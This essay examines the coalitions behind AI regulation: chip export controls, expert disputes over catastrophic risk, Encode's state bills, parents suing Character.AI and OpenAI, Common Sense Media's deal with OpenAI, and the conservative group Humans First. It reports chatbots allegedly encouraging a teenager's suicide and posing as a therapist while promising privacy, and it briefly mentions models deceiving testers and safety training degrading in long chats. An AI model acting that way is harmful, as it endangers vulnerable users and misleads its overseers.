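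Chip export controls come in the middle of that sequence, where both sides can support them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the best, and only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print them. This concentration gives governments unusual control over the supply. China hawks can support restricting chips because it preserves an American lead, and people in AI safety can support it because it limits how many developers can build the most dangerous systems. A government that tracks chips also has some of what it would need to verify a treaty.

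People in AI safety were part of this alliance from the start. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET, a Georgetown think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, proposed using chip controls to keep China dependent on democracies for chips. Flynn, an effective altruist, later ran for Congress with more than $10 million in support from a group funded by Bankman-Fried. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The administration announced sweeping chip controls the next month.

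Jason Matheny worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and later ran the US intelligence agencies' research arm before becoming CSET's founding director and then head of RAND. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND $6 million to spend at his discretion, and he assigned it to RAND's center on technology and security. Matheny has authority on national security, but he was already part of the movement's network. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, better fit the description of new messengers. Both signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

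By 2025 the alliance over chips had grown well beyond these experts. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their best products to American customers before selling them to China. Its Senate backers included Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. AI safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, and Microsoft and Amazon reportedly did too, though they also stood to get chips sooner. Nvidia opposed it. The Senate included the measure in its annual defense bill that October, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December. That month, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China.

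Even successful chip export controls improve safety only if the leading country uses its lead for safety. Suppose that American companies are 6 months ahead and that the controls extend their lead to 18. They could use the extra year to test and contain their next models and still be ahead, or they could build the next two generations and reach an uncontrollable system earlier than they would have without any competition. Export controls don't affect which they choose. Influencing that choice takes a rule on American developers, which a hawk who wants the biggest possible lead has a reason to oppose.

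Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Hinton was glad Anthropic warns about the dangers of its technology but unconvinced that it should carry on in case China gets there first. The international body that he and 400 scientists proposed would be of limited use without China. People can favor both that body and chip controls, just as Cold War rivals signed arms treaties while restricting trade. But the more a campaign presents China as the danger, the harder it becomes to ask the same audience to trust an agreement with China.

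### When the experts disagree

Bengio and Hinton get much of their standing from the Turing Award, which they shared with LeCun. LeCun doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, and disagreement between experts of equal rank weakens an argument from authority.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is coherent because someone can find Hinton's numbers too high and still think the problem deserves serious work. However, only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety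 fellowship in Cambridge that Field belonged to.

The people who worried least were the least familiar with AI safety's basic ideas. Field suggests that better explanations would help, and they might. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so the pattern doesn't show that reading about it convinced them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a blunter objection in September 2026. He said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20 percent figure was "not grounded on science". He is right that nobody has measured it. Hinton's comparison with the bus doesn't help here, because it takes the 10 percent for granted, and that is the number in dispute. What does help is asking what an outsider should conclude from the disagreement. Someone who gave equal weight to Hinton's estimate and to a flat zero would land between 5 and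 10 percent, and few people would board that bus either. (Averaging has its own problem, which is that anyone can drag the result upward by naming a high enough number.)

I find the complaint about policy expertise more persuasive. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. The software did become very good at this. But radiologists also do other work, hospitals and insurers adapt slowly, and the United States still has a shortage of radiologists. Hinton had understood the technology much better than the institutions around it. Knowing that a model might deceive its testers tells a scientist little about whether licensing, liability or a treaty would work best. Bengio seems to accept this, since he says LawZero needs its board for decisions that are "not just technical". Retired admirals and former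 national security advisers have the opposite gap, because they know how states bargain but rely on others for technical forecasts.

Scientists can also acquire a stigma unrelated to effective altruism. In the October interview in which he answered Huang, Hinton called President Trump "a corrupt, senile felon". A Republican senator who knows nothing about Hinton's funding can now dismiss him as a partisan. Hinton has also made a prediction that his critics can check. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports his warning that AI could cause a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Although Hinton said only that this "could" happen, Huang will probably cite it as a failed prediction if no such incident occurs by the end of 2027.

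## Youth groups, parents and child-safety campaigners

Hinton warns about what AI may do in the future, but Encode began by opposing a kind of software that courts were already using. The youth group became one of the busiest AI safety lobbies in the United States. In 2020 California voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will skip court or be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica had found high rates of racial bias in a similar tool. According to The Hindu, Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old in San Jose, founded Encode Justice, now Encode, to oppose the measure.

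EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that about 56% of voters rejected the measure to mandate pretrial risk assessment. But the teenagers who opposed it had rich allies. The American Bar Association attributes the defeat to an unlikely pairing of civil-rights groups and the bail industry, which stood to lose its business.

At the time, Revanur worried that institutions would trust AI that wasn't good enough. In May 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, that friends had tried and failed to persuade her to worry about much more capable systems. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out during her first year of college and she began using such models every day. She now thinks society underestimates what AI will be able to do.

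Encode then turned to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It cosponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required them to test for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Encode also cosponsored. That law requires the companies to publish safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. Encode also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it helped pass. The Illinois law requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices, a requirement Encode had wanted in SB 53 but had to give up in negotiations.

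California lets organizations that cosponsor a bill take part in negotiations over its text. Revanur says that Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53, used its place in those negotiations to keep the law's coverage of models that companies run internally before release. She has an interest in crediting Encode, but she also acknowledges that new reasoning models had already alarmed legislators and that a group of experts convened by Newsom had recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

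Encode, the organization behind these bills, is no longer much of a youth movement. Revanur found that unpaid high-school and college volunteers could generate calls to Congress but seldom changed the result. Encode now has ten staff members and mainly brings together groups that already have a stake, including mothers whose children died after using AI companions.

### Encode and the five kinds of tie

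Encode's earliest funding had little to do with AI safety. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks nonprofits, names the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, as an initial funder in its profile *Encode Justice*. Two AI safety donors came later. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists a grant to Encode for general support. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $516,000 for Encode from Jaan Tallinn, one of LawZero's first donors, though recommendations don't always become grants. The same round recommends $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Encode does not name Coefficient Giving among its funders.

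Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees, and says employees at every one of them have donated. An employee with valuable stock has much the same financial interest as an executive, though less power over the company. However, these donors are funding advocacy for rules that their employers have often resisted.

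Personal ties are mainly with AI safety organizations. According to Encode's staff biographies, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and its senior policy counsel, Brian McGrail, both worked at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Its California director, Seve Christian, was the lead legislative aide on SB 53 before joining Encode, which cosponsored the bill. Such moves are common in state politics, but similar connections embarrassed the congressional fellows.

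The intellectual tie is closer than the financial one. Revanur uses the phrase "the most important century", which Holden Karnofsky popularized, and talks about switching between "soldier" and "scout" mindsets, a distinction from a book by Julia Galef that many effective altruists have read. She recommends lunch at Constellation, a Berkeley workspace full of AI safety researchers. She would be comfortable among effective altruists, but that doesn't mean her case rests on trillions of future people. She describes herself as an outlier in AI safety circles, and Encode doesn't present itself as part of the movement.

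Coordination is the tie Encode advertises. Its co-executive director Adam Billen runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies who oppose federal preemption.

A hostile researcher could therefore connect Encode to Tallinn in one step and to effective altruism in two. But Encode can answer the complaint from the left that AI safety ignores existing harms, because it spent its first years working on one. Revanur had made the same point on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI*, whose description calls the divide between AI ethics and AI safety "illusory".

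### Parents in court and in Congress

The parents took up the issue after a death or an injury in the family. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. That October Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had since rehired the founders. Her lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

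In January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and in four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes the agreements as "in principle", and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the terms. No jury heard the case, the settlement left open whether the chatbot caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's ruling on speech.

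Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT coached him, and OpenAI denies responsibility. *This proposed California ballot initiative aims to protect children*, a news summary, attributes part of the growing public interest in children's online safety to Adam's death. Other parents have since come forward, including Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*).

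On September 16, 2025, Matthew Raine, Garcia and a Texas mother who withheld her name testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Raine said a homework helper had become his son's confidant and then a "suicide coach". Garcia said the chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, and had never told her son to talk to a human. The Texas mother said Character.AI had tried to hold her to terms her son accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100. A few hours before the hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced plans to estimate users' ages and restrict what ChatGPT would discuss with teenagers.

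Parents were present again on October 28, when Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with four cosponsors, three of them Democrats. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The next day Character.AI said it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by November 25. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the decision came amid a growing number of lawsuits from families, so the bill was at most one of several pressures on the company.

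The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026. Bereaved parents watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The full Senate had still not voted on the bill in late June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). The House passed its own package of child-safety bills on June 29. In August a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some on chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

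Some opponents have no stake in AI companies. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties and privacy groups find the GUARD Act's language too broad. ITIF, a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, objects that the bill would adopt the worst features of age verification, cut parents out of the decision and deny teenagers chatbots that might serve as tutors or coaches.

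Still, the chatbot bill got further than the licensing plan that Hawley drew up in 2023 with Richard Blumenthal, one of the bill's Democratic cosponsors. That plan never came to a vote, while the chatbot bill cleared a committee unanimously six months after they introduced it. The comparison can't isolate the parents' influence, because a ban on AI companions for minors costs the largest AI companies far less than needing a license to operate. But it does show that senators of both parties agreed much more easily on protecting children.

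California acted sooner. On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, which Garcia had supported. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and to keep sexually explicit material from them. It also lets people sue over violations. The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause other specified harms.

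### Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether and OpenAI

AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, had been rating films, games and apps for parents for about two decades. ParentsTogether, another family organization, had campaigned in 2021 against a planned version of Instagram for children. Both approached chatbots much as they had earlier products. In 2025 ParentsTogether and the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, had adults pose as children on Character.AI. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, about one every five minutes. Common Sense Media testified in Congress about chatbots. According to its website, it also polled the public on the moratorium and urged supporters to defend the states' powers.

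Neither organization grew out of effective altruism, but Common Sense has had close dealings with AI companies. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI on guidelines and education, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). The next year OpenAI's lobbyists worked against AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. After the veto, Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a California ballot initiative on the same issue.

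OpenAI responded with its own initiative, which CalMatters (2026) says largely reflected existing law. Under the terms of both initiatives, whichever got more votes would prevail. On January 9, 2026, the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the combined measure, which would require companies to identify young users, give parents controls, ban advertising aimed at children and stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with them.

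LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety advocates, including Tech Oversight California, thought the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the campaign committee's only funder and had pledged $10 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Steyer may have judged that a compromise OpenAI would pay for was better than an expensive fight he might lose. But parents would not have guessed from the committee's name that all its money came from OpenAI.

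In May 2026 Common Sense also launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products and sets standards for them. The institute has a $20 million annual budget, and its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense told CNN that funders will have no say in the institute's operation or research. Its published ratings don't seem to have been influenced by funding. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media’s Youth AI Safety Institute*, it has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", though Anthropic's Claude got the milder "moderate risk".

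People who distrust AI safety because of effective altruism will find little to object to at Common Sense. But if their concern is that AI safety is too close to AI companies, they have more reason to worry about Common Sense than about Encode, which turns down corporate money.

### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy*, named Disney, a former adversary, as a possible buyer of some of its assets. The parents' lawsuits were expensive and ruined the company's reputation, but they may not be the only reason it failed. Google had hired away its founders in 2024, and the company had given up open-ended chat with teenagers a year before the filing.

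Character.AI's bankruptcy sale raised a new child-safety problem. The company was offering its models, its training data and its users' private conversations, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that one of the company's chatbots had posed as a therapist and promised a tester complete privacy. Jones argued that the judge should pause the sale until someone established whether the company had any right to the data it used to build its models.

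In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue and the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### What the campaigns would bind

The measures fall into two groups, depending on whether they apply to frontier developers or to chatbots that minors use.

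| Measure | Backers | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Encode | Frontier developers | Veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Encode | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Encode | Frontier developers | Law since December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Encode | Frontier developers | Law since 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Megan Garcia | Companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors | In force since January 2026 |
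| California AB 1064 | Common Sense Media | Companion chatbots for minors | Veto, October 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Bereaved parents | Mainly companion chatbots for minors | Awaiting a Senate vote in late June 2026 |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Common Sense Media and OpenAI | Chatbots that minors use | Joint proposal, January 2026 |

The groups overlap less than their shared platforms suggest. Encode does take part in child-safety work, and Revanur says its general counsel checks partners' bills for threats to free speech before Encode supports them. Two other demands serve both sides. A ruling that a chatbot is a product would expose any developer to lawsuits over harm to people of any age. Blocking federal preemption preserves states' power to pass the laws each side wants, so Encode and Common Sense could fight the moratorium together even though they wanted different things from the states.

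### Would children's laws help against a catastrophe?

The argument that they would starts with OpenAI's admission, after the Raines sued, that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of its safety training could degrade. OpenAI had trained its model to follow a rule but couldn't be sure the model would follow it. Hinton worries about a larger version of this problem. A regulator that learns to test for this failure, demand the company's records and order a fix can use the same skills on a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

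Safety institutions have grown this way before. In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 that requirement allowed a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration to hold up thalidomide, a sedative that legislators had never heard of in 1938. The drug went on to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

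Bruce Reed works on AI at Common Sense and was a senior aide to President Biden. In *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (2026), he points out that even the Trump administration now wants advanced models tested before release, and asks why children's chatbots should get less scrutiny. If the same officials and testing organizations end up handling both, money for one will help pay for the other. Revanur values state laws on frontier AI less for the safety plans, which many companies were already writing, than for creating state offices that could act quickly if Washington doesn't.

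The first objection is that most children's laws regulate who may talk to a model and how, through age checks, break reminders and bans on companions, but not what the model can do. Character.AI could satisfy its critics by locking teenagers out, without making the model any safer. The most dangerous system might also be one that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write code or design its successor. SB 53 covers such a model, but a law about minors' chatbots wouldn't, because no child would use it.

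Lawsuits are also poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. They deter a company only up to what it can lose, and $32 million would cover little of the damage from an attack on a power grid. Courts learn from a series of injuries, each of which leaves someone able to sue, but a loss of human control might happen only once.

Political effort can also go to the wrong place. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety introduced by August 2026 and argues that many of them copy ineffective rules for social media. A legislator who has passed one of these bills can tell voters that the AI problem is being dealt with. Companies can use children's safety as a bargaining chip, as when negotiators offered to exempt child-safety laws from the moratorium, which would have left rules on frontier developers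 exposed. Companies can also help write the rules. McQue reports that Google and other companies have worked on state chatbot bills while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

The drug law of 1938 helped with thalidomide because it covered every new drug and made the manufacturer prove safety first. A standard for children's cough syrup would not have helped. AB 1064 came closest to the drug law among the child-safety measures, because its rules depended on what a chatbot could foreseeably do and would have given companies a reason to find out before children used it. Newsom vetoed it partly because he feared that companies would respond by shutting minors out altogether. Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would shut them out.

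## Populist and religious conservatives

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who introduced the GUARD Act, was fighting technology companies years before ChatGPT came out. In 2019 he proposed taking away the biggest platforms' legal immunity for what users post unless they could show they moderated it without political bias. In 2021 he published *The Tyranny of Big Tech*. By then many conservatives shared his anger, because Twitter and Facebook had suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol. Many of them now see AI as a more powerful product from the same billionaires.

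Effective altruists took no part in that quarrel. The populist and religious right also objects to AI for reasons most effective altruists would reject, including some that would apply even if AI were perfectly safe.

### Jobs and borders

By May 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the podcast *War Room*, had been warning Trump's followers for more than a year that AI could devastate employment, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Hawley shares this worry, and in November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill that would make large companies tell the government how many people they lay off because of AI.

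The fight over AI also continues an older one over immigration. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how visas for foreign engineers had already set Trump's base against the technology investors around him, including Elon Musk and David Sacks. Voters who think Silicon Valley prefers foreign workers to Americans are easily persuaded that it would rather use software than employ either.

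Hawley also worries about catastrophic risks from AI. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring companies from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal program to test for dangers such as loss of human control. The proposal is close to what many people in AI safety want, although Hawley's distrust of the industry began with social media.

### A false god

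Transhumanism is the belief that people can and should use technology to escape the limits of human biology. Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered the subject for *War Room*, told Woolf that building AI was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian, objects that AI's builders want to copy the human mind and then make something greater, in effect a god.

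That objection applies to some of AI safety's founders as well as to the companies. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before he started the Future of Humanity Institute. Many people in the field fear superintelligence because it might go wrong, and would welcome a safe one that cured disease and aging. Allen would still see the safe version as a usurper. He has never been convinced that AI will bring collective ruin, though he thought the "doomers'" warnings were strong enough to build a movement on.

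Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, tried to join the two arguments at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. He told the audience that superintelligence was a false god that would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Miller had noticed that talk of extinction leaves many people unconcerned, so he spent most of the speech on a future in which everyone survives. AI tutors would teach children Bay Area values, families would live on welfare because no one could find work, and lonely people would choose artificial lovers over spouses. He compared AIs to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate.

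His conclusion was more radical than most AI safety proposals. He wanted a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence and wanted the public to treat anyone building it as an outcast. He answered the usual objection about China by arguing that the two countries were racing off a cliff, so neither would gain by cheating on an agreement to stop.

Miller is also a longtime participant in effective altruism and has taught a university course on it. He is a conservative himself, with two small children, so he could believe both the movement's reasons and the conservative ones. Some may still suspect him of repackaging the movement's conclusions for a conservative audience, but the reasons he chose to present show only what he expected that audience to care about.

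Religious unease about AI leads people to different policies. Fortune (2026) reports that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of idol. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the central issue for the right is "man's place in the cosmos": God made people in his image, and nothing should supersede them. Yet the Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted AI to accelerate responsibly, not slow down. One of them, Jeff Grenell, trains pastors and lets them use AI to outline a sermon but not to write it.

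Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, became concerned about AI after an AI companion nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. According to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a reprinted New York Times article, he then hosted a discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance's advocacy arm. That arm takes donations from some people with ties to effective altruism. Grayston has since spoken at other churches and helped write materials for other clergy. He had found the problem himself, though the Alliance gave him information and probably some of his vocabulary.

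Pope Leo XIV, who is not a populist, has a much larger audience. When he took office in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly to honor Leo XIII, who defended industrial workers in an 1891 encyclical. He also said that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. A year later, he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican had already warned in January 2025, under Pope Francis, that putting something made by humans in God's place would be idolatry.

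Miller cited Pope Leo approvingly in his speech. Bannon, who is Catholic, had attacked Leo's election as a vote against Trump, and Leo has since criticized the treatment of immigrants in the United States. An American nationalist can agree with him about AI while distrusting him on almost everything else. His authority also does not depend on AI safety donors, since the church was teaching about labor and human dignity long before anyone funded the field.

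### How Humans First began

Humans First is a harder case, because it combines a chair whose loyalty to Trump is beyond doubt with direct descent from an AI safety organization. The fullest account of its origins is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and its predecessor's grants are part of the story.)

Allen was using the phrase "humans first" by May 2025. That summer he began talking with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, about a new group. In January 2026, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a colleague at the center, incorporated the California organization that became Humans First. The center also lent it money to get started.

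People at the center asked Steinhauser and others to suggest someone to lead its conservative half. He recommended Amy Kremer, who had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later co-founded Women for Trump. Kremer helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6 attack on the Capitol, but she took no part in the attack. She also promoted false claims about the 2020 election and Barack Obama's birthplace. Steinhauser wanted her because she could draw large numbers of ordinary people to a cause.

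A second AI safety group was gathering conservatives at the same time. In early January, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans. According to the reporter Tina Nguyen, they didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. The Future of Life Institute later published the declaration the leaders agreed on, and Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it.

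Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing, and Kremer led the right. The group toured Florida in support of Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, then held a meeting in a Manhattan church hall. Spitfire News, which covers online culture and politics, reported that the audience there was mostly liberal and that Allen sat in a back corner.

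The organizers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inclusion of Anthropic weakens the suspicion that the group was working for Anthropic's friends. The organizers also warned the audience that AI could outthink people and kill everyone. When reporters asked about money, the organizers acknowledged that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group.

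### The astroturf charge

Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, posted on X that Humans First was "a censorship power play". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that about 75 people were in the hall and that Sacks's post was viewed more than 21 million times. Musk called the matter "troubling".

Sacks was sharing *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel argues that effective altruists couldn't sell regulation to conservatives under their own name because their donors are Bay Area progressives. So, he says, they built a group that looked populist, recruited Allen to vouch for it, and left its founders off the website. He thinks their real aim is to let hostile institutions decide what AI may say.

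Schachtel is right about the incorporation, and that people reading the website wouldn't have learned who set the group up. He overstates the link to effective altruism when he describes the Future of Life Institute as funded by the movement, since most of its money came from Vitalik Buterin. He is also partisan. Transformer identifies him as an adviser to Innovation Council Action and groups him with the "accelerationists", who want as few limits on AI as possible.

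Kremer appeals to the same fear of censorship as Schachtel but reaches the opposite conclusion. Her press release in April said that the billionaires who "deplatformed President Trump" now wanted to build dangerous AI without restrictions. Which of them a conservative agrees with depends on whether companies or regulators seem more likely to silence people. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen has little to do with political speech, but an official who can withhold approval from a product has leverage over the company that makes it. Trump's allies would be giving that leverage to his successors as well.

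Allen told NBC News that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged". The Center for AI Safety responded on X that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better.

### Kremer takes over

Exactly a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a grassroots conservative organization with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that a joint group was never going to succeed because left and right use different language and work differently. In Transformer's view, the attacks also played a large part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, quit over the split. The left wing began to form its own organization, and McCoy departed too.

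Kremer rejects the astroturf charge. She says she learned what effective altruism was only a couple of months earlier, took no money from Dustin Moskovitz and is "not for sale". She also told the Examiner that Moskovitz hadn't given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First was already separate when she joined.

Kremer is roughly right about Moskovitz, given Open Philanthropy's exit grant in 2023. The claim about separation is harder to accept, because the center's people looked for someone to do her job. Humans First still hadn't repaid its loan in August 2026. Kremer said it would raise money to repay it over the next several months but declined to give the amount, and the group didn't answer Transformer's question about other funders.

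### A letter to Trump

In May 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 of his allies, asking him to require testing and government approval of powerful AI models before companies deploy them. The signatories wanted controls as serious as those on nuclear material and aircraft for AI that could help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* quotes Kremer complaining that a ham sandwich faces more regulation than AI does.

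About three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Bannon, Miller, Steinhauser, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. So the signatories included one effective altruist and at least two people from AI safety organizations.

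Signatories can sincerely endorse wording they didn't write if they believe the text and can defend it, as with the scientists' statement on extinction. The phrase "frontier AI systems" comes from AI policy experts and probably didn't originate with a Tea Party veteran. But Bannon told Axios in his own words that testing must be mandatory and that the government must approve the models.

Trump didn't grant the request. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the administration abandoned its early ideas for mandatory checks. Trump's executive order instead set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to give officials access to new models 30 days before release.

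### The turn to data centers

In June Kremer announced a day of protest against data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI. She said in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) that the gap between elites and the conservative base reminded her of 2009. The group planned at least 13 rallies in five states. By the day of the protests, July 18, there were 142 in 42 states, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*.

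Many of these were small local campaigns that Humans First had invited to sign up. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested a local project in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. One organizer, Renee Spaziani, learned from a reporter that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. The Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* describes a protest in Charles Town, West Virginia, with 12 to 15 protesters, one of them in a Democratic candidate's T-shirt, and no evidence there that Humans First was conservative.

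Fox News made a similar complaint in *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026), which reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had grown by converting people into Republican voters. From the left, Spitfire News accused Humans First of rallying New York leftists while Republicans quietly ran it. Both complaints can be partly true, because people who oppose the same building often have different politics.

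Campaigning on data centers drew more people to Humans First but took it further from the subject of the May letter. A version of its protest website, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, rejects a national moratorium on data centers and defends each community's right to fight for a fair deal. It lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and ending with existential risk. Limits on a data center's noise and water use would help the town's residents, but the company could still train the same model there.

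By October, Humans First had moved toward a broader agenda. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes its "America First AI Policy" platform. Many people in AI safety would support the export controls. The visa restrictions come from the right's older dispute with Silicon Valley, and they could also keep out foreign safety researchers.

### What remains of the ties

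The split changed some of the group's ties much more than others.

| Tie | At the launch, March 2026 | After the split, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Loan from the Center for AI Safety, which had received over $12 million from Open Philanthropy | Loan unpaid in August; other funders unknown |
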